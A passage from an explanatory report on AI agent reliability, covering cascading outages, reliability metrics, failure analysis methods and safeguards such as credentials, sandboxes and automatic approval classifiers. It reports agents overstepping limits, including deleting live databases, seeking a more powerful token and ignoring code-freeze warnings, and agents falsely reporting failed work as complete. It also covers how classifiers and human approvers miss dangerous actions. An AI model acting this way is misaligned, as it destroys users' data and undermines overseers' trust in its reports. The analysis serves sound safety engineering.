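The clean-up deleted the plan because of its age, without checking whether anything was using it. Some of the agents in Jones and colleagues' experiments made a similar mistake when they treated original files as clutter. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented all three Enactors from installing another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. AWS had included spare Enactors so that the system could survive the failure of one, but this fault arose from two of them working at the same time.

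The deletion took effect at 11:48 pm, and every program that looked up the address after that failed to connect. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am, but parts of the outage lasted almost 12 hours longer. If the missing address had been the only problem, the outage would have ended within minutes, as programs picked up the corrected entry.

### How an overload outlasts its cause

AWS rents out virtual machines that run on many physical servers. To start new virtual machines on a server, a management program needs a lease on it, which is a temporary registration that the program must renew every few minutes. Renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired across the region while DynamoDB's address was missing. Virtual machines that had already started kept running.

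When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to restore all the expired leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The program stayed busy but made no progress, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

For example, suppose a manager handles 100 requests a minute in order of arrival, and each request expires after five minutes. If 2,000 servers each send a request at the same time, the manager completes 500 before the rest expire. The other 1,500 servers then send new requests. If the manager does not discard expired requests, it spends the next 15 minutes processing them. By then the new requests have expired too, and the servers have sent more. After the first five minutes, the manager never completes another request in time, even though the original fault is gone and the manager works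 as fast as before.

This would continue until engineers emptied the queue. If they then admitted only 500 servers at a time, the manager could serve the remaining 1,500 in 15 minutes. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for the situation and tried several other measures before doing something similar. At 4:14 am they began to limit incoming work and restart selected machines, which cleared the queues, and by 5:28 am the program had restored every lease.

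The recovery then overloaded the next system, which distributes the network settings that newly started virtual machines need before they can communicate. This system developed its own backlog, so some machines went into service before their settings arrived, which caused the automatic health checks to give wrong results.

A load balancer spreads incoming traffic over several machines, and AWS regularly checks each one and removes it from service if it seems unhealthy. This protects users as long as few machines are affected, as does stopping a self-driving car when its software can't identify a safe action. In this case, however, healthy machines failed their checks because their network settings arrived late, then passed the next check and failed again. The automation kept removing them and putting them back. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays caused the automation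 to remove still more capacity.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten machines can each handle 100 requests a second and 800 arrive each second. The service can lose two machines without trouble. If false alarms remove three machines, the remaining seven can handle only 700 requests a second, and users get errors even though all ten machines work. AWS's engineers ended the connection errors at 9:36 am by turning off the automatic removal, which brought all the healthy capacity back. They turned it back on at 2:09 pm.

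Another safeguard failed during the outage. AWS had built its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if requests to that system failed. Instead, the system returned invalid answers, which the safeguard did not cover, so the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours, when many of them would have wanted to report a problem.

A robotaxi backlog could sustain itself too, because stopped cars obstruct other cars. In the invented fleet, 300 cars are waiting and 20 assistants answer 20 requests a minute. Once the power returns, requests fall to the ordinary 10 a minute. But if each waiting car obstructs others enough to cause one extra request every 20 minutes, the 300 cars add 15 requests a minute. The total is then 25, and the queue keeps growing even though every traffic light works. With only 100 cars waiting, the total would be 15 and the queue would shrink.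 The tipping point is 200 cars, where new requests match the 20 a minute that the assistants can answer.

No published data show whether San Francisco passed such a tipping point, although Smith suspected that poor queueing could produce "spiraling delays". The calculation shows why the timing of a suspension matters. Taking cars off the road reduces both ordinary and extra requests, as AWS's engineers reduced the load by limiting incoming work, and it is much easier before the tipping point than after it. The number of waiting Waymo cars had been growing for almost an hour when the company suspended its service.

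AWS's changes target the loop as well as the original fault. AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the timing error, and it is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. It also plans to admit work according to queue length and to test how the lease program recovers at scale. The limit on removals will leave some faulty machines in service for a while, on the reasoning that a few bad machines do less harm than the loss of many good ones.

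## Measuring reliability and analysing failures in advance

AWS discovered during its outage that it had no established procedure for clearing a backlog of expired leases. Engineers try to find such gaps beforehand, either by running a system many times and measuring its behaviour, or by analysing how it could fail. Measurements of AI agents are recent and still rough. Most of the methods for analysing failures are decades old and need some adapting for agents.

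### What average accuracy leaves out

Developers usually summarise an agent's performance as its average accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes. This measure treats all failures as equally bad. Suppose agent A fails in 1% of sessions, and each failure costs $10 to fix. Agent B fails in only 0.1% of sessions, but one in a hundred of its failures wipes a database, at a cost of $500,000, while the rest cost $10 each. Over 100,000 sessions, A's 1,000 failures would cost $10,000 in total and B's 100 failures would cost about $501,000, roughly 50 times as much, even though B is more accurate.

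An average can also hide how much an agent varies from one attempt to the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of programming agents on unfamiliar code, ran each task five times. Claude Fable 5.1 was the least consistent model on individual tasks, with a standard deviation of 16.9 points. Its good and bad runs cancelled out in the average, so its overall score varied by only about 0.4 points, the least of any model.

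In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra solved 15 tasks in all five runs, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can check several attempts and keep the best would do better with Opus 5.5. An agent working on a live database often gets only one attempt, which favours GPT-6 Astra despite its lower average.

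### Twelve measures of an agent's reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposed twelve measures to supplement accuracy. They fall into four groups, based on recurring concerns in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries. Consistency measures whether the agent behaves the same way each time, and robustness measures whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often and how badly it breaks rules.

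The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 research and reasoning tasks from the benchmark GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores, which range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

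| Group | Measure | What a high score means | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Runs use the same kinds of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Runs take the actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Runs cost similar time and money | 0.68–0.81 |
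| Robustness | Faults | Tool errors hardly lower accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Changed data formats hardly lower accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Rewording the request hardly lowers accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks rated 80% likely to be right are right 80% of the time | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures | 0.54–0.75 |
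| Predictability | Brier score | Confidence is close to the result on each task | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Few runs break a rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm severity | Violations are mild when they occur | 0.39–0.88 |

The main finding is that accuracy rose much faster than reliability over two years of model releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. But the size of the gap depends partly on the scales. Accuracy across the 15 agents ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87, because even a very weak agent can score well on some reliability measures. The tests cover only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

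### Consistency

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers calculate the share p of a task's runs that succeed. Pass-or-fail results have a variance of p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

An agent's score is the average of its scores on all tasks. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. A 90% success rate scores 0.8², or 0.64. Even at that rate, if the runs are independent, the agent will complete the task eight times in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9⁸).

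The score measures consistency, whether the agent succeeds or fails. The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker, with 16.7% accuracy, scores 0.80 because it usually fails the same tasks. The score also tends to be too high when there are only a few runs, because they can all have the same result by chance. With five independent runs, a task with a true success rate of 90% scores about 0.71 on average, and one with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2. In a preprint of the paper, an error in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so the preprint's consistency figures are too low.

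*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims, running each task 20 times per model. It checked the final state of the database, so an unwanted extra change counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs but completed only 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. The small open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% all 20 times.

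If Opus 5 had an independent 66.5% chance of success on every run of every task, it would complete a task 20 times in a row only about 0.03% of the time. Its actual figure is far higher because it handles nearly half of the tasks reliably and struggles with the others. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a similar pattern in data from METR, which evaluates AI models. All runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. The 43% above therefore applies to a single task with a 90% success rate, and an agent with 90% average accuracy may do much better on most tasks. A company can benefit from this if it can identify the tasks its agent fails and avoid assigning them to it.

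### Robustness and predictability

Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its ordinary accuracy, capping the result at 1. When they injected faults, such as failed logins and tool errors, with a probability of 20%, most agents' scores barely fell. Rewording the request without changing its meaning lowered scores more, particularly on GAIA, where an agent that reads a question slightly differently may begin a very different search.

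Fault robustness measures only whether the agent finishes the task, so an agent that gets past a failed login by using somebody else's password would score as robust. The good fault scores therefore do not necessarily conflict with the meltdowns that Jha and colleagues observed after ordinary errors. A company needs to examine how its agent recovered as well as whether it did.

To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was in its answer. Calibration compares these ratings with actual success rates. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always rates its confidence at 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Discrimination measures how often a success gets a higher rating than a failure. Random ratings would score 0.5, and the most accurate agent on the tracker scores 0.54.

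The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always answered "50%" would give no information and score 0.75. Nine of the 15 agents score lower, so their ratings were less useful than that constant answer. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Claude models, but discrimination has not improved noticeably on GAIA.

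An agent's final message is also an unreliable warning of failure. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study of ten models running in Claude Code, where three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

### Safety and harm severity

Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks none of a list of rules, such as checking a customer's identity. GPT-4o acted as the judge, rating how severe each violation was. The researchers converted its ratings into weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If w is the weight of the worst violation in a run, then

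harm severity score = 1 − average of w over the runs with a violation

Despite its name, a higher score means less harm. Leaving out clean runs prevents a large number of them from hiding how bad the violations are. The combined safety score then multiplies frequency by severity:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average w)

Recent models break the rules less often. Wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity. But in the tracker, nine of the 15 agents have a harm severity score below 0.5, which means their violations average above medium severity.

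The weights also understate disasters. A wiped database counts for at most four times as much as a minor wrong output. An agent that wipes a database in one of every 1,000 sessions and does nothing else wrong gets a safety score of 0.999. An agent that makes a minor error in one of every 100 sessions gets 0.9975, so the agent that wipes databases looks safer.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averages hide rare disasters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts many of their measures but does not combine them. It requires a company to set a minimum result for each measure before testing starts, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

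### How many clean tests are enough

Even if a failure occurs in only one session out of 10,000, a company that runs 1,000 sessions a day has about a 63% chance of seeing it at least once within ten days. The chance of getting through 10,000 independent sessions without it is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%.

Tests are unlikely to reveal such a failure. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of a clean record in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives approximately

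r ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

Current benchmarks are much smaller than that. Li and colleagues ran each model about 10,000 times, so even a perfect record could not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 3,400 runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each model 130 times on τ-bench. An agent that deletes a live database in one session out of 1,000 would have about an 88% chance of completing 130 such runs without deleting one. This weakens Rabanser and colleagues' suggestion that their measures could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release, since the tests would have had to provoke the failure.

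Engineers use accelerated testing to provoke failures deliberately. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating tests on the conditions most likely to cause trouble, such as corrupted memory, unauthorised targets and tool faults. Suppose an agent gets a permission error in one session out of 50. If it does no damage in 600 tests that all include such an error, the rate of damage after the error is at most about 3/600, or 0.5%. Permission errors would then cause damage in at most about 1 in 10,000 sessions. Showing this with ordinary tests would take about 30,000 of them. But the calculation covers only that one error, and the company must know how often the error occurs in real use.

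### Evidence with an expiry date

According to Pan and colleagues, a claim that an AI system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. For example, a hypothetical agent might maintain a company's customer database at night, deleting expired test copies and moving old orders to an archive. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to test. A usable claim would be that the agent permanently loses customer records in fewer than one session in 10,000 when it runs with a named model, set of tools and login, and nobody else is changing the database's structure.

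Rabanser and colleagues doubt that this approach works for agents yet. An agent may meet arbitrary websites, tools and instructions, so nobody can list all its operating conditions or say how often each will occur. They present their measures as a practical substitute until researchers can define those conditions. Their objection is strong for a general assistant but weaker for the database agent, which has one job and few tools.

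Test results can also become outdated, so Pan and colleagues want a company to retest the affected parts whenever it changes the model, prompt, tools or workflow. This is demanding when providers release new models every few months. A company that has run 30,000 trials without a failure on one model can't assume the same result for its successor, which may fail in different ways even if it is better on average.

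After deployment, the company needs to record how much the agent is used and how often it fails, but public incident reports seldom include both. Pan and colleagues show how failure counts and rates can differ, using 479 disengagements in California from December 2017 to November 2019. A disengagement is when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Waymo had the most disengagements (224) but the lowest rate (0.083 per 1,000 miles). Zoox had 58, but its rate was about seven times as high.

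Trends need similar care. Waymo's rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied more than a simple model of random events allows. After correcting for this, the researchers could not distinguish the fall from chance. Cruise's fall of about 7% a month could still be distinguished from chance after the correction. For a database agent, the rate would be measured per session or tool call instead of per mile.

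### Failure modes and effects analysis

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a system and each step of its work could fail, what would follow, what might cause the failure, how anyone would notice, and what could prevent it. Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI. Their entry for unsafe actions lists causes such as a mistaken target and excess permissions, and warning signs such as attempts to use credentials or run destructive commands. The suggested controls include an independent check on each action and a way to undo it.

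Many engineers also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to set priorities. Here are three failures of the invented database agent, with invented scores:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the live database instead of a test copy | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |
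| Skips the archiving, so the disk fills up and orders stop | 7 | 4 | 3 | 84 |
| Puts the wrong date on its nightly report | 2 | 10 | 8 | 160 |

Multiplying the scores gives a wrong date the same rank as the loss of the whole database. The scores only put failures in order, so their product has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily five times worse. The list of failures, causes and controls is still useful without the product, and the company can deal with the most severe failures first.

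Analysts using FMEA usually consider one failure at a time, so the resulting table does not easily capture combinations of failures. The deletion in the first row, for example, would be much less serious if the agent's token could not delete live data or if the company had a working backup.

### A fault tree for the lost database

A fault tree starts with the event that engineers want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. Engineers join causes with an AND gate if all of them must occur, and with an OR gate if any one is enough. If the causes are independent, engineers multiply their probabilities at an AND gate. For rare events, they can add the probabilities at an OR gate to get an approximate result.

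The invented company permanently loses its database if the agent tries to delete the live volume, its token permits the deletion, and the backup fails. Suppose the chances in any one session are 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Then

1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

Over 10,000 sessions, the chance of a permanent loss is about 1%.

Now suppose the company keeps the backup on the same volume as the database, as at PocketOS. Deleting the volume then also deletes the backup, so the chance that the backup fails rises from 1 in 100 to certainty:

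1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1 = 1/10,000

Changing only where the company keeps the copy makes the risk a hundred times as high and raises the chance of a loss within 10,000 sessions from 1% to 63%. The agent, its token and the backup software are the same in both cases.

All these probabilities are invented, which is the usual objection to fault trees for new technology. Few companies know how often their agent attempts a wrong deletion. If each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the true risk is 27 times the calculated one. Such errors affect comparisons between designs less than they affect the total. If separate backups fail once in 100 times, moving the backup to the same volume multiplies the risk by 100, whatever the first two probabilities are.

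The tree also covers only the causes somebody thought of. For example, an agent could empty the tables through its ordinary login, without a permissive token. If it does so once in 10,000 sessions and the backup again fails one time in 100, this adds another one-in-a-million chance per session and doubles the total.

These failures are also not always independent. A backup that has stopped working stays broken until somebody tests it, so its failures come in long stretches rather than in one random session out of 100. An agent may also look for a more powerful token because its own has just failed, as the PocketOS agent did, in which case the wrong deletion and the use of the permissive token are connected.

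Copies of one model do not fail independently either. Suppose the company has a second agent review every deletion, and in tests the reviewer misses one bad deletion in ten. If the two agents' errors were independent, the rate of wrong deletions would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But if the reviewer uses the same model and shares the first agent's misunderstanding in half of the cases, it misses all of those and a tenth of the others, or 55% in total, and the rate falls only to about 1 in 1,800.

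Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* offers some evidence of such shared misunderstandings. It examined tasks that GPT and Claude models passed on some runs and failed on others. About 74% of the time, all the failing runs of a task got the same field wrong in the same way. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but the result is consistent with the co-failures that Pan and colleagues cite. A reviewer that works differently from the agent, such as a fixed rule that blocks the deletion of live volumes, is less likely to share its mistake.

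### Systems-theoretic process analysis

*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) points out that fault trees concentrate on parts that fail, but an accident can happen when every part works. Thomas (2018) gives the example of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that crashed after landing in Warsaw in September 1993, killing two people. The aircraft's software allowed braking only if the weight on both main landing gear legs or the speed of the wheels showed that the plane was on the ground. The plane landed on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The software did what its designers had specified, but the wheel brakes did not work for four seconds, nor the reverse thrust for nine. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold from 6.3 tonnes to 2.

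Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for accidents of this kind. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, explain it for engineers who are using it on real projects. It treats safety as a matter of control, in which a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
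2. Draw the control structure, with its commands and feedback.
3. Find the commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about.

For the invented company, the losses are the permanent loss of customer records and a long interruption to orders. The agent controls the database, and its feedback consists of query results and error messages. The harness and the staff control the agent in turn. In the third step, the company goes through the kinds of unsafe command that Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, lists:

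| Kind of unsafe command | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Giving the command causes a hazard | It deletes a volume that holds live data |
| Not giving the command causes a hazard | It is unsure which orders are old enough to archive, so it moves none, and the disk fills up |
| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | It deletes old orders before the archive has finished copying them |
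| The command stops too soon or continues too long | It blocks new orders during a repair, meets an error and stops without unblocking them |

In two of these examples, the agent does too little. The disk fills up because the agent doesn't act, and customers can't order because it stops too soon, much as a cautious robotaxi can block a junction. A company that thought only about forbidden commands would miss both failures, and the rule "stop if anything goes wrong" would cause the second.

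In the fourth step, analysts look for explanations, which often lie in the feedback the agent receives. The agent might delete the live volume because the list of volumes does not show which environment each belongs to. It might delete orders too early because the archive program reports "success" when it accepts a job, before finishing it. The records would then be lost even though every program worked as its designers intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) raises the same possibility for AI systems. AWS's address failure was partly of this type, since the slow Enactor relied on a check that was correct when made but had since gone out of date.

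Each unsafe command leads to a constraint on the system. For example, the harness must block the deletion of an order until it has read back the archived copy. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to advanced AI and derives a constraint for models that outgrow their safeguards. The system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. For the database agent, this could mean automatically suspending its permission to delete after an upgrade to a new model, until the company has repeated its tests.

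STPA does not require probabilities, so it avoids the invented numbers in the fault tree, but the company cannot use it to work out which of the unsafe commands is most likely. It also depends on an accurate drawing of the control structure. An analyst at PocketOS who did not know about the stray token would have left out the agent's connection to the live database.

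## Limiting what an agent is able to destroy

Once a company has listed the unsafe commands its agent might give, it can either instruct the model not to give them or set up its systems so that they fail. An instruction is text in the model's input and only changes what the model is likely to do, whereas a barrier outside the model works the same way regardless of the model's output.

Instructions help. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless jobs, such as tidying a folder, in which they could easily do more than the user wanted. In a set of paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped 17.1% of the time when the request didn't say what it was allowed to touch, and never when it did. But users rarely write out such limits, and even emphatic instructions can fail. According to SaaStr, Replit's agent kept changing code during Lemkin's freeze despite eleven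 warnings in capital letters.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a one-page file of rules for coding agents alongside a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests before they reach a simulated service. With the gate in place, agents made forbidden requests in 5 of 90 trials, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked all 11 requests. With no gate and a neutral file instead of the rules, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 trials. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never ran these trials with the rules file and no gate, so the study can't show how much the file would have helped by itself. The file also lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, because Codex followed a rule that conflicted with the task.

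Barriers fail too. Faults in the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 147 of the reports a guardrail did not stop the harmful action, and in 130 a fixed policy was too loose or too strict for the task. Some reports had both problems.

| Barrier | What it receives | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The login or token sent with a request | Whether the holder may perform this operation |
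| Separate environments | A request from the test system | Whether it has any route to live data |
| Rule on a built-in tool | The tool's name and the file's location | Allow, refuse or ask |
| Command filter | The text of a command | Allow, refuse or ask |
| Sandbox | A running program's attempts to use files or the network | Allow or refuse |
| Human confirmation | A description of the proposed action | Yes or no |
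| Second person's approval | A colleague's request for access or for a change | Yes or no |

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Under the rule of least privilege, a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. The service that receives a request enforces this limit, so the limit holds regardless of which tool the agent uses or what it assumes about its target. Short-lived access tokens add further protection, because an agent cannot use an expired token it finds in an old file. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS database, offers agents a connection with both protections. According to Abdelwahab, the user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the short-lived tokens are never stored in a file on the user's machine.

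Working out what access a task needs is often hard. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) examined a classifier that grants permissions task by task. Permission to read a database accounted for 34% of the excess access that remained, weighted by severity. One permission label often covered two actions with different risks. For example, the same permission might let an agent read a product list and every customer's bank details, and a classifier can only grant or deny both together.

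Permission rules also depend on matching each tool to the right permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) simulated rules that banned a whole category of action, with an automatic system sorting tools into the categories. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

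Permissions are also often wider than their owners realise, as in the Kiro case. Even Dhuri, who was studying such boundaries, accidentally left four AI companies' access keys where every agent could read them. One agent printed all four keys, but no agent used a key belonging to another agent's provider.

### Separate test and live environments

If the test system has its own database and logins, an agent working there cannot reach the live data. This is safer than relying on the agent to notice which system it is in. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of maintenance task in 2,208 wordings, many of them vague, with confirmation switched off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. Agents were barely less likely to act when the wording placed the task on a shared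 or live system.

At the time of the Replit deletion, a single database served both development and production, which Lemkin had not realised. On 20 July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company had begun to separate the two automatically, as NDTV reported. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and reads live data through a read-only copy.

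The separation between test and live databases is weakest when developers move their work to the live system. When a Replit user publishes an app, the agent's changes to the structure of the test database also apply to the live one. If the agent removed a column of customer data in testing, publishing will remove the live column too. Replit flags such changes, lets the user try them on a copy and waits for approval, so the safety of the live data depends on the user reading the warning.

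Some users dislike the extra work of keeping production and development databases separate. In the forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one user accepts the reasons for the separation but finds it annoying in an app that is changing quickly. Others in the thread suggest ways to join the two databases again.

### Rules, filters and sandboxes

A harness runs its own built-in tools, so it can check the location of every file they read or write. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor allowed all writes inside the project by default, while Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot prompted the user first. But an agent can also use the shell to run any program on the machine, and the rules on built-in tools don't apply there. This gap played a part in 77 reports.

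Most harnesses try to block destructive commands by comparing each shell command with a list of patterns, sometimes more than a hundred. These filters contributed to 52 reports because they check a command's text and not its effect. Many different commands can delete a file, and the same command can do different things in different places. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command to clear out old build files and rebuild a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files. In another, where the build instructions define "clean" differently, the identical command deletes the source code and its history.

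Their alternative, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed environment that it can restore. It then gives a separate model a short report of the files the command changed and the connections it tried to make. In 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, Caper allowed a harmful outcome in 7.8%, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. It blocked 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. Wu and colleagues designed these tasks to defeat approval based on a command's text, which favours Caper, but it also did best on a broader set of 682 tasks, allowing harm in 6.7% compared with at least 14.8% for the others. Caper cannot reverse anything that leaves the sealed environment, so it cuts off the network and reports only the attempted connection. It could show that an agent had tried to contact a hosting provider, but not what the provider would have deleted.

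A sandbox limits what a command can reach, however the command is worded, but the command can still damage anything inside the sandbox, which usually includes the project. A sandbox also blocks useful work, such as tests and builds that need files outside it. Most harnesses either leave the sandbox off by default or offer to rerun a failed command without it, and repeated offers push users to disable it. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports that involved a poorly fitting sandbox.

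### Human confirmation and approval fatigue

A person may know things that no filter can check, such as whether a colleague still needs a file. Pausing to ask also seems to reduce harm. In Qu and colleagues' tests, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing. In three more permissive harnesses, they overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7%, depending on the harness. The harnesses also differ in other ways, so pausing may not explain the whole gap.

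In ordinary use, nearly every prompt is harmless. Suppose 1 prompt in 2,000 is dangerous. A user who approves everything without reading is right this often:

1,999 ÷ 2,000 = 99.95%

The user learns nothing from this record, because a careful reader would have answered all but one of the prompts the same way. At 100 prompts a day, a dangerous one appears about once in 20 working days. Reading 2,000 prompts carefully, at 15 seconds each, takes more than eight hours. Users gradually stop paying attention, which engineers call approval fatigue.

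Inadequate user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions proceed without an approval prompt, and in 31, the prompt showed a command whose effect the user could not judge from its text.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts were probably safe, so the figures don't prove carelessness. The August article also describes an experiment that provides better evidence. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Developers on a live system might be more careful,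 since the testers had none of their own data at stake, but that would not explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

People seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A harness can therefore save its prompts for actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where an agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking but needs confirmation to write elsewhere. In the platform's standard approval mode, the agent must also ask before submitting a job. If such rules cut the 2,000 prompts to 20 and the dangerous one is still among them, the user can read them all carefully in five minutes.

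It may be that only a few of an agent's actions need a person's attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and judged that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of all the calls came from agents with some visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. These figures are rough because Claude made the judgements with limited knowledge of the customers' systems. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 200 calls in a session would take one or two irreversible actions on average.

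### Automatic approval

AI companies increasingly use a second model to approve an agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A classifier checks most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. By 12 November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

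The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the total only to 943.

Less obvious cases are harder for the classifier to catch. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. It missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

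If 1 action in 2,000 is dangerous, then at those rates the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in a set of 200,000, along with about 800 harmless ones. About nine in ten blocks would be false alarms, which is tolerable because the agent can usually try another approach without disturbing the user. An outside test found much worse performance. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a miss rate of up to 81% and reports that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

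OpenAI's version reviews only actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which rejected seven. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach, but the paper warns that it is not a guarantee.

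Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's classifier can open the files a command would run, and that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. They don't say how many dangerous actions it misses. All three companies sell the agents they test, and their tests differ too much to rank the products. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

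### A second person's approval

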